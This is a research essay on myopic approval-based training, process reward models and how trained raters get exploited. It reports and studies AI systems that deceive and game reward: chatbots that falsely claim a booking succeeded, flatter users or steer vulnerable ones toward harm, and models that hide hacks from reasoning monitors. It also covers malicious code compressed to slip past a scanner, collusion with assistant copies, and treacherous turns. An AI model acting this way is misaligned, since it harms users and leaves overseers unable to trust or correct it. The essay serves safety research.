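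Lightman and colleagues moved to harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 step labels. Their process reward model, built on GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when choosing among up to 1,860 attempts. On 234 newer math and science exam questions, with 100 attempts each, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

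The two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison in which their large model labelled the training data for smaller models. Step labels gave better results than final-answer labels at every data size. The likely reason is credit assignment, since only step labels show where a solution went wrong.

But Lightman and colleagues never used these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. There was no reinforcement learning, so no reward flowed back to earlier steps and that model had no chance to adapt to the rating model's weaknesses. Their raters also knew the correct final answer, which a person approving a step in an unfinished project would not. The collection is large, but it has only about 1.5% as many step scores as the 53 million in the R1-Zero example.

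### Why DeepSeek set step scores aside

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave three reasons for not using them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check for correctness, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, training against a learned rater "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the rater takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

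DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on reasoning tasks by rewarding correct final answers and the required format, without constraining the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward for each answer reinforced or discouraged all the reasoning in it, so earlier steps got credit for later success.

These results strongly support outcome reward where an answer key exists, but they are weaker evidence about tasks without one. DeepSeek says its failures do not show that step scores cannot work. Its first objection matters less for agents, because messages and tool calls already divide their work into steps. Its second objection matters more because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, it is often unclear whether an agent's action is correct, so researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

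### Step rewards that bring the outcome back

Interest in step rewards has returned as agents take on longer tasks. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that as a task gets longer, a single reward at the end gives less information about each step, and that information is noisier. Nearly all the work it reviews on step-level supervision aims to avoid human step labels, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as costly, slow and hard to scale. Many of the substitutes for these labels use the task's final outcome.

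*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents that use terminals and other software. It gives each step the reward

o + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) ÷ m

where o is the outcome of the whole task and each r is a separate judgement of the step by a model that has seen what happened immediately afterwards. An earlier study had found that combining step scores and outcomes in this way consistently beat outcome reward alone on graphical interfaces, text games and coding. However, even a myopic version would give no protection against multi-step hacks, because each step's own reward contains the final result.

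*AttnSR* (2026) measures which earlier steps a model attended to when it wrote its final response. Training reinforces those steps if the attempt ended better than a running average and penalises them if it ended worse. On ScienceWorld, a test of science tasks, performance improved at every checkpoint with 29.9% fewer interactions. The method is a more precise form of outcome reward, designed to pass credit from the end of an attempt back to earlier steps.

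Other systems don't use the task's outcome directly, but later scores can still affect the reward for earlier steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which deals with data-analysis agents, describes summing or averaging step scores into one reward for the whole attempt. If a developer trains on that reward, training can still reinforce an early step that helps the agent fool the rater later.

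*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a form of step reward that does not change which policy is best. Let Φ be an estimate of how promising a situation is, and give each step a bonus equal to the change in Φ. With γ set to 1, the bonuses over three steps add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

If Φ is zero whenever a task ends, the bonuses add up to −Φ₀ whatever the agent did. The guide presents this as an advantage because the bonuses speed up learning without distorting the goal. But a hack that earned the highest reward before the bonuses were added will still earn the highest reward afterward.

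Myopic training on the same bonuses gives a different result, because the later terms are no longer there to cancel the first. The agent now maximises

(immediate reward) + Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The last term is the same for every candidate step, so it does not affect the choice. The rest is MONA's objective, with Φ as the approval. The same step scores can leave a multi-step hack fully rewarded or remove the incentive for it, depending on whether earlier steps get credit for later rewards.

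*ViStep-RL* (2026) tested rewarding an agent for the change in its progress instead of the current level. Rewarding the level gives an agent credit again for progress it has already made. With the change, a 3-billion-parameter visual agent completed 25.8% of one set of tasks, up from 22.6%. The method updates the model action by action instead of over the whole attempt, which brings it closer to myopic training than most of this work. But it scores progress the agent has already achieved, so it would not help a rater recognise a step whose benefit comes much later.

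### Over-optimising a trained rater

Training an agent against a learned rater usually improves the agent's work at first. Past a certain point, the rater's score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a "gold-standard" model in place of people, because human labels would have cost too much. They trained other raters on its judgements, optimised language models against those raters and checked the results with the gold-standard model. For reinforcement learning, the true gain followed the formula

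gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from where it started. (It is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence.) The number α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the rater's errors hold it back. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and the whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times as far. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, quality peaks when d is about 2.7 and is back at its starting level when d is about 7.4.

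Both numbers depend on the rater's size and how many judgements it was trained on. Gao and colleagues found a smooth pattern for size, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they gave no explicit law for the number of judgements. A developer therefore cannot use their formula to work out how many careful judgements would keep a rater reliable through a given amount of training.

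The problem persists without a separate rater. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train an agent directly on people's preferences. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

An agent trained myopically can still mislead a rater within one step. In the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model fooled its judge with fake comments inside a single solution. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that agents trained directly on process reward models can exploit regular quirks in the scores without reasoning any better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a rater that rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

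During training, the rater also has to judge problems and solutions unlike those in its own training data. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the two standard sets they were trained on. They also did worse than general language models that were only prompted to criticise each step.

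DeepSeek reports that language models acting as judges resisted hacking well when they compared a short answer with a known correct one, but that this approach did not extend well to long or open-ended writing. A model that approves a step in advance has no correct answer to compare it with. Research has also focused on steps that are easier to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that most work on process reward models still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right.

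### Keeping a trained rater accurate

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels as training goes on. Lightman and colleagues labelled most of their data in ten rounds. After each round they retrained the rating model, then asked people to check the wrong solutions it rated most highly. In smaller, simulated experiments, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random, but when they repeatedly retrained the model that chose the solutions, the process became unstable and brought no improvement.

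That method also needs an answer key to find the wrong solutions. For a MONA agent, people could instead label the new steps that the trained model scores highest, without seeing what those steps led to. This group is the most likely to include steps the model overrates.

Averaging several judgements takes fewer resources. DeepSeek's rater for open-ended answers learned from comparisons by another language model, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. However, averaging removes only the errors that the judgements do not share. Suppose each judgement has a typical error of 1 and half of its variance is common to all of them. Averaging ten judgements reduces the typical error to 0.74, and adding more cannot reduce it below about 0.71. An agent can learn to exploit the shared errors. Using the lowest score instead of the average would make this harder, but it would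 also penalise good steps that only some raters recognise.

Calibration makes scores match frequencies, so that steps rated 80% likely to be correct are correct 80% of the time. Heath's best run calibrated scores with an S-shaped curve. Such a curve always rises, so it cannot change which of two steps a single rater scores higher. Calibration could matter in Camera Dropbox only because the approval there combined two probabilities.

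Calibration is more useful for deciding which steps need a careful rater. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores each step by the model's probability that the step contains no error. A developer could send the steps with uncertain scores to people. But a model calibrated on ordinary steps may be confidently wrong about the steps an agent has learned to choose.

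Developers can also stop training before the decline starts. DeepSeek used its learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking. Developers also commonly penalise the agent for moving far from its starting behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance is not directly related to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise the new behaviour is. They add that the right penalty strength is hard to set if nobody can detect the hack.

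A small number of careful ratings can help a developer decide when to stop training the agent. If the developer regularly draws 400 of the current agent's steps at random and has the careful rater approve or reject each one, the results estimate the share of good steps to within about 5 percentage points. If that share falls while the trained model's scores rise, the agent has probably begun to exploit the model. A rater who uses the 85-judgement tree, which takes 2 hours and 50 minutes per step, would need more than 1,100 hours for each sample. The check also misses any mistakes that the careful rater would make too.

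## Does a more far-sighted rater bring manipulation back?

Regular checks by a careful rater protect training only if the agent hasn't also learned to influence that rater. In his 2020 critique of myopic training, Ngo argued that the rater's foresight creates this risk. A rater who sees far enough ahead to train a capable agent has to work out what the agent is planning, and the plan may contain material that would mislead the rater.

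### A novel written one paragraph at a time

Ngo's example is an agent trained to write bestselling novels. Its developers worry that it might try to influence them, so they have it write one paragraph at a time and reinforce each paragraph using only that paragraph's score. Ngo assumes that a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone.

The agent plans a good novel that also contains a lot of pro-AI propaganda, and submits the opening paragraph. To judge where this opening leads, the rater predicts the paragraphs that will follow, and so reads the propaganda. This sways the rater, who scores the opening slightly higher than it deserves. Training then reinforces the thinking that produced the plan.

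The argument depends on four claims:

1. To train an agent that can compete with one trained on outcomes, the rater has to judge each step by what it will lead to.
2. In a long project, this takes a detailed prediction of the agent's later steps.
3. If those later steps would manipulate the rater, a prediction that detailed contains the manipulative material.
4. The material affects a rater who reads it in a prediction much as the real thing would.

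If all four are true, the rater has to choose between detailed predictions, which allow manipulation, and vague ones, which can't be used to train a competitive agent.

This does not contradict Theorem 3.1, under which a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states. The influence in Ngo's example follows a different path:

opening paragraph → rater's prediction of the rest → rater's opinion → approval of the opening

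The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to control the rater's current approval, and the rater's foresight gives it one more way to do so. The agent doesn't have to write the propaganda later, because an opening that merely led the rater to imagine such a novel would earn the same score.

### Can a rater foresee persuasion without being persuaded?

People often predict that a message will persuade others without changing their own minds. A campaign manager can tell that an advertisement will win votes and still vote for the other side. A rater who knew only that later chapters would make readers more favourable to AI could give the opening a lower score without reading those chapters.

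Ngo anticipated this reply. He asks how the rater would know that the propaganda isn't part of what makes the book a bestseller. To find out, the rater would have to analyse the propaganda closely, and so be exposed to it. This is a problem if approval is a forecast of sales. But if the developers don't want propaganda however well it sells, the rater only needs to know that it is there. The rater will then also reject some honest novels with a strong political message.

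Ngo thinks ordinary plans are probably more fragile than manipulative ones, so a slightly imprecise prediction is unlikely to lose the manipulation and keep everything useful. A rater who wants an agent to build a rocket has to foresee, months ahead, which nuts and bolts it will need. A small error there ruins the rocket, whereas an argument can still persuade people when it is paraphrased.

But the rater could filter a prediction by the kind of detail it contains instead of blurring all of it. A bolt's size, material and load fit in a table, which is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of AI. The rocket example therefore supports Ngo's argument less than the novel example does, because a novel's wording is the product.

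Even with a novel, developers could separate reading from rating. One group would read the predicted chapters and answer the same questions about AI before and after. The rater would see only the change in their answers, such as a rise in average support from 5.0 to 6.5 out of 10. This method would miss any influence the questions didn't cover, but it shows that a rater can learn about predicted persuasion without being exposed to it.

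The loan experiment offers some support for Ngo. The frozen model that finished the task in the rater's place was a crude stand-in for a person, but it served as a forecasting tool, and the agent learned to manipulate it through the tone of its summaries.

### Turning approval into reward

Ngo also has a mathematical argument that myopic training is less distinctive than it looks. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking step a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. For any M, define the reward

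R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

The optimal value of a step is its reward plus γ times the best value available afterwards. Adding that second term to R cancels the amount that the formula subtracts and gives M, so M is the optimal value function for R. An agent trained perfectly on R in the ordinary way would therefore prefer the same steps as a myopic agent trained on M.

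For example, suppose an agent has two steps left, γ is 1, and it can now choose X or Y:

| | Approval now | Best approval on the last step | Equivalent reward now | Total for an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Y | 5 | 8 | 5 − 8 = −3 | −3 + 8 = 5 |

The myopic agent chooses X because 6 is more than 5, and the ordinary agent chooses X for the same reason.

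Therefore, if the approval scores favour a dangerous plan, making training myopic does not remove the danger. The formula also undermines the hope that myopic training produces an agent that doesn't think ahead. Planning helps an agent work out which steps will score well, whether the score is an approval or a sum of later rewards. Shah agreed that myopic training doesn't necessarily lead to myopic thinking.

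But the equivalence fails if the agent can influence its scores. Suppose Y also gives the agent a chance to win over the rater, who then adds 10 to the next score. Y is now worth −3 + 8 + 10 = 15 to the ordinary agent, which switches to Y. The myopic agent still compares 6 with 5 and takes X. MONA was designed to provide this protection, but the formula leaves it out because it rests on the assumption that nobody can interfere with the scoring.

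Ngo accepts this exception but doubts that it matters much for tampering with the training software. He thinks basic precautions would make tampering so difficult that an agent would be unlikely to discover it by accident, and that an agent that managed it would already have wanted to tamper. He takes manipulating people more seriously because it can start small and grow with each reward. He still leans towards thinking that a myopic agent good enough to compete would have this problem too, for the reason the novel illustrates.

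Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the formula requires rewards that depend on the action taken, because a reward that depends only on results cannot reproduce every approval function. He also argued that the equivalence proves little. If approval for each step is a random number, the agent behaves randomly, yet its behaviour is optimal for some reward function. Most reward functions favour gaining power, but it would be absurd to conclude that this agent seeks power.

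Shah's practical objection was that someone who already has approval scores has done the credit assignment, so converting the scores into rewards only makes the agent do it again.

### How dangerous are a rater's mistakes?

Shah thinks the main advantage of approval is that small mistakes in it are unlikely to encourage a catastrophe, whereas small mistakes in a reward can. His discussion with Ngo used the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent is rewarded for each berry, it has reasons to acquire land, money and influence, since these lead to more berries. A rater who saw it trying to take over the world to get more berries would disapprove.

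Ngo replied that a rater who approves whatever leads to more berries will also approve of gaining power, if their predictions are right. If the rater would notice and penalise a power grab, a person designing rewards could do the same. He also objected to calling an error small because it affects few situations. One mistake in how the rater forms approval can affect scores everywhere.

A rater who only forecasts berries has the weaknesses that Ngo describes. If the rater also checks whether the step is honest, legal and within the agent's instructions, approval has the benefit that Shah describes, because a power grab fails those checks no matter how many berries it would bring. Ngo is right that a reward could include the same checks, but in ordinary training the agent would also gain by preparing, many steps ahead, to pass them dishonestly.

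Turner added that a dangerous plan needs approval many times. If a plan has 20 steps and the rater has an independent 50% chance of approving each one, the rater approves the whole plan about once in a million attempts. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't independent, since the rater asks the same question each time. If the rater has a 10% chance of holding a mistaken belief that makes every step look good, the plan succeeds at least 10% of the time. Turner's argument is stronger when different people, with different information, judge the steps.

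Another participant noted that the danger depends on how hard the agent searches. An agent that searched every possible action for the highest approval might find an extreme plan, particularly if approval has no upper limit. A realistic agent would more likely manipulate only the rater and the rater's immediate surroundings. Capping scores would reduce what an extreme plan could gain.

Hubinger proposed using imitation to avoid the problem. If training rewards an agent for matching what the rater would have done, nobody has to predict the consequences of its outputs, and a manipulative output gets no reward unless the rater would have produced it. Ngo called this a reasonable point but did not expect imitation to compete with other methods. Imitation also doesn't train the agent to find better steps than the rater's own.

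### Persuading the rater within one step

Ngo assumed that a paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone, but real steps can be much longer. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely below the size at which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous. This allows long steps for a weak agent but might require very short ones for a strongly superhuman agent. Most environments have a natural step size, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Even a step of that size can be enough for a long argument or an email that causes a great deal of harm.

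In the version of the method that Karnofsky and Byrnes discussed, an agent may think privately for hours before it proposes one short email. It can use that time to work out how the rater will react to different wordings. Limiting the email to 100 words gives the rater less to check, but the agent can still choose those words just as carefully.

Letting rewards flow back over several steps makes this harder to control. With a horizon of three, training credits step 1 with the rewards for steps 1 to 3. But training also shapes the agent's behaviour at step 3 using rewards up to step 5, so the rewards for steps 4 and 5 can indirectly influence step 1. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, though probably less harmful than optimising for the later rewards directly.

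Persuasion can work even on a careful, rational rater. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on a theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a persuader chooses what evidence to produce and the listener draws the correct conclusion from it. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed steps are good, and a rater approves any step that is at least 50% likely to be good. With no further evidence, the rater approves none of them. The agent then attaches the result of a test that all 30 good steps pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. The rater knows exactly how reliable the test is, so they correctly conclude that a step that passes has a 50% chance of being good, and they approve all 60.

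The agent hasn't lied, but it wins approval twice as often as it deserves. The theory assumes that the persuader commits to a test in advance, and training could have a similar effect by giving an agent fixed habits about which evidence to offer. In Cheng and You's experiments, reinforcement learning made even small language models significantly more persuasive. The obvious remedy is for the rater to choose the test.

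### What models have learned to do to raters

There is direct evidence that training on human feedback can produce this behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of the situations, and repeatedly updated it on conversations that the users had liked or disliked. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four kinds of conversation:

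| Conversation | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to give in to a temptation, such as drug use | 1 | To encourage it |
| A user asks about politics | 1 | To agree, however extreme the user's view |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to do something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks, making the user more likely to do it |

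Two of the four had only one turn, so the chatbot earned its approval with a single message and myopic training would have changed nothing.

In a further experiment, only some of the users who described a temptation would reward encouragement. These users had background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

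The remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harm but improved the models' results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When allowed to write out private reasoning, the models mostly used it to justify whatever training had rewarded.

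The researchers chose the simulated users' weaknesses, so these results don't show how common such weaknesses are among people. Paid raters also differ from users who want encouragement. But a pool of raters will include some who are easier to persuade, and an agent can target them only if it can tell who will read its proposal. Assigning raters at random and hiding their identity from the agent would be a simple precaution, though it would not help against weaknesses that all raters share, such as being unable to see that the booking had failed.

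Williams and colleagues also cite *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, published the same year by Wen and others. It found that training on human feedback can cause models to mislead paid raters into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model to persuade, with a reward based only on how far it changes someone's beliefs, substantially increases misaligned behaviour. Such a reward does not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. Some of the resulting fabrications were deception and others were ordinary factual errors. Explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that considered the methods used could together make the model better behaved and more persuasive. This is encouraging for step-level approval, because a rater can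 judge an agent's methods as well as their effect.

Agents may also adjust their behaviour to the rater they think they have. *Why do models task game* examines models that earn credit without doing the task as intended. For one of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro, this behaviour depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. If agents behave better when they expect a capable rater, tests with the best rater will overstate how honest they are with an ordinary one.

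### An expert who predicts the wrong thing

A rater who relies on an expert's foresight has to consider the expert's incentives. If a prediction market pays traders only for forecasting an agent's reward, traders will rate a promising hack highly, as in the loan example, and better traders will do so more reliably. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of hiring someone whose interests differ from yours.

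The rater could instead ask the experts whether a careful panel would approve the step after studying the whole plan and hearing the best objections to it. For a random sample of steps, the panel would meet before anyone acted, so no outcome would influence approval. But the experts would be paid for predicting the panel's verdicts, so a plan that could fool the panel would still get a high score.

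### Assistants that share the agent's weights or aims

Amplification often uses copies of the agent as the rater's assistants, and a copy might favour the agent. *Open Problems in Myopia* gives an example of how cooperation could arise even between agents that care only about the present. Two players can each cooperate or defect, but their actions may get swapped. If they are uncertain enough about whether a swap will happen, each expects a payoff of 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and −1 if both defect. Each then does best by cooperating, because a player who defects may be defecting against itself.

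An assistant that shares the agent's weights could reason in a similar way and overlook the agent's tricks. Setting the two against each other might not help. In a debate that pays one side r and the other 1 − r, a copy that is equally likely to be on either side expects

(r + (1 − r)) ÷ 2 = 0.5

whatever it says, so it has no reason to expose a lie. In practice, a model's instructions usually tell it which side it is on, and training rewards each copy according to its side. Deliberate collusion would therefore require a model to care about something other than the score it receives.

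A more ordinary risk is that an agent and an assistant that are copies of one model will find the same things convincing. If the rater also tends to follow the assistant, the agent in effect approves its own work, even without planning to.

Developers could use an assistant from a different family of models and reward it only for faults that people confirm. They could also test it on hacks that the agent has produced. These are less likely to be missed because of shared habits if another model or a person finds them. An older, frozen copy is a weaker safeguard because the agent can still learn how it reacts, as in the loan task.

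### Goals that reach past the score

In all the routes so far, manipulating people raises the agent's score. An agent could also manipulate people to pursue a goal that nobody rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning does not encourage.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* distinguishes two ways an AI might become dangerous. In the first, it seeks a little power during training, nobody notices, and the reward makes it bolder. Byrnes accepts that step-level approval largely solves this problem. In the second, the AI behaves well throughout training and then turns on people when it gets the chance. Approval does not address this problem, and a long private thinking period may give the AI some of the skills it would need, since planning, inventing strategies, knowing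 what it is unsure about and modelling its auditors all help it produce a step that scores well.

Training would not necessarily remove the long-term goals an agent may pick up by learning to please its rater. Byrnes expects the kind of AI he has in mind to keep the first goal it finds that predicts its rewards well, even if another goal would predict them equally well. The two goals would lead to different actions only in an unfamiliar situation, where a single irreversible step could make any later correction useless. Shorter thinking periods would reduce this danger, but Byrnes doubts that an agent limited to them could do much valuable work. Karnofsky is more hopeful and thinks the problem is noticeably less likely under this kind of training than when developers reward unintended outcomes.

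Some experiments suggest that habits learned from flawed scores spread to other tasks. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model to hack tasks where hacking did little harm raised its rate of successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the habit may not spread as easily between different kinds of work.

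This matters for MONA because MONA leaves single-step hacks in place. If a rater keeps rewarding small deceptions within single steps, the agent may become more willing to carry out longer ones, even though no reward flowed back from them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related change, in which a model came to favour hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities went on. A rater's written instructions may therefore be poor protection if the agent can infer what the rater actually rewards.

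### When the score covers the agent's reasoning

Raters can look for manipulation in what an agent writes as it thinks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, during coding tasks. This could reveal reward hacking far more effectively than checking only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

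It is tempting to lower the score whenever the reasoning reveals a hack. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that training directly on a model's written reasoning can hide hacks instead of preventing them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes its analysis of one such training run:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
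| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. If those features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, it went from 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in its reasoning, to 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning some of its hacks. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems.

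MONA can prevent some forms of concealment. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent sends malicious software, and a scanner checks all outgoing code. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would not learn this, because compressing the code would not look useful even to a rater who had never thought of the trick. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria.

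But in Google's run, training put pressure on the same text that had revealed the hacks. A rater who scores a step together with its explanation creates a similar incentive. If a candid explanation scores 3 and one that omits the real reason scores 7, the agent gains 4 by leaving the reason out. That gain is immediate, so myopic training doesn't prevent it. Explanations meant to help a rater recognise surprising good steps can therefore become less informative about bad ones.

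One suggestion is to let the agent think privately before each step and to score only the proposal and explanation it then presents. A separate monitor would read the private reasoning and warn people about hacks, but its findings would not affect the score. The separation may be imperfect because the same model writes both texts, so a habit of leaving things out of explanations could spread to its private reasoning. When the monitor finds a hack, developers can keep the warnings useful by repairing the task or the rater's instructions. If they instead keep retraining until the warnings stop, they may select for a model that hacks without writing about it.
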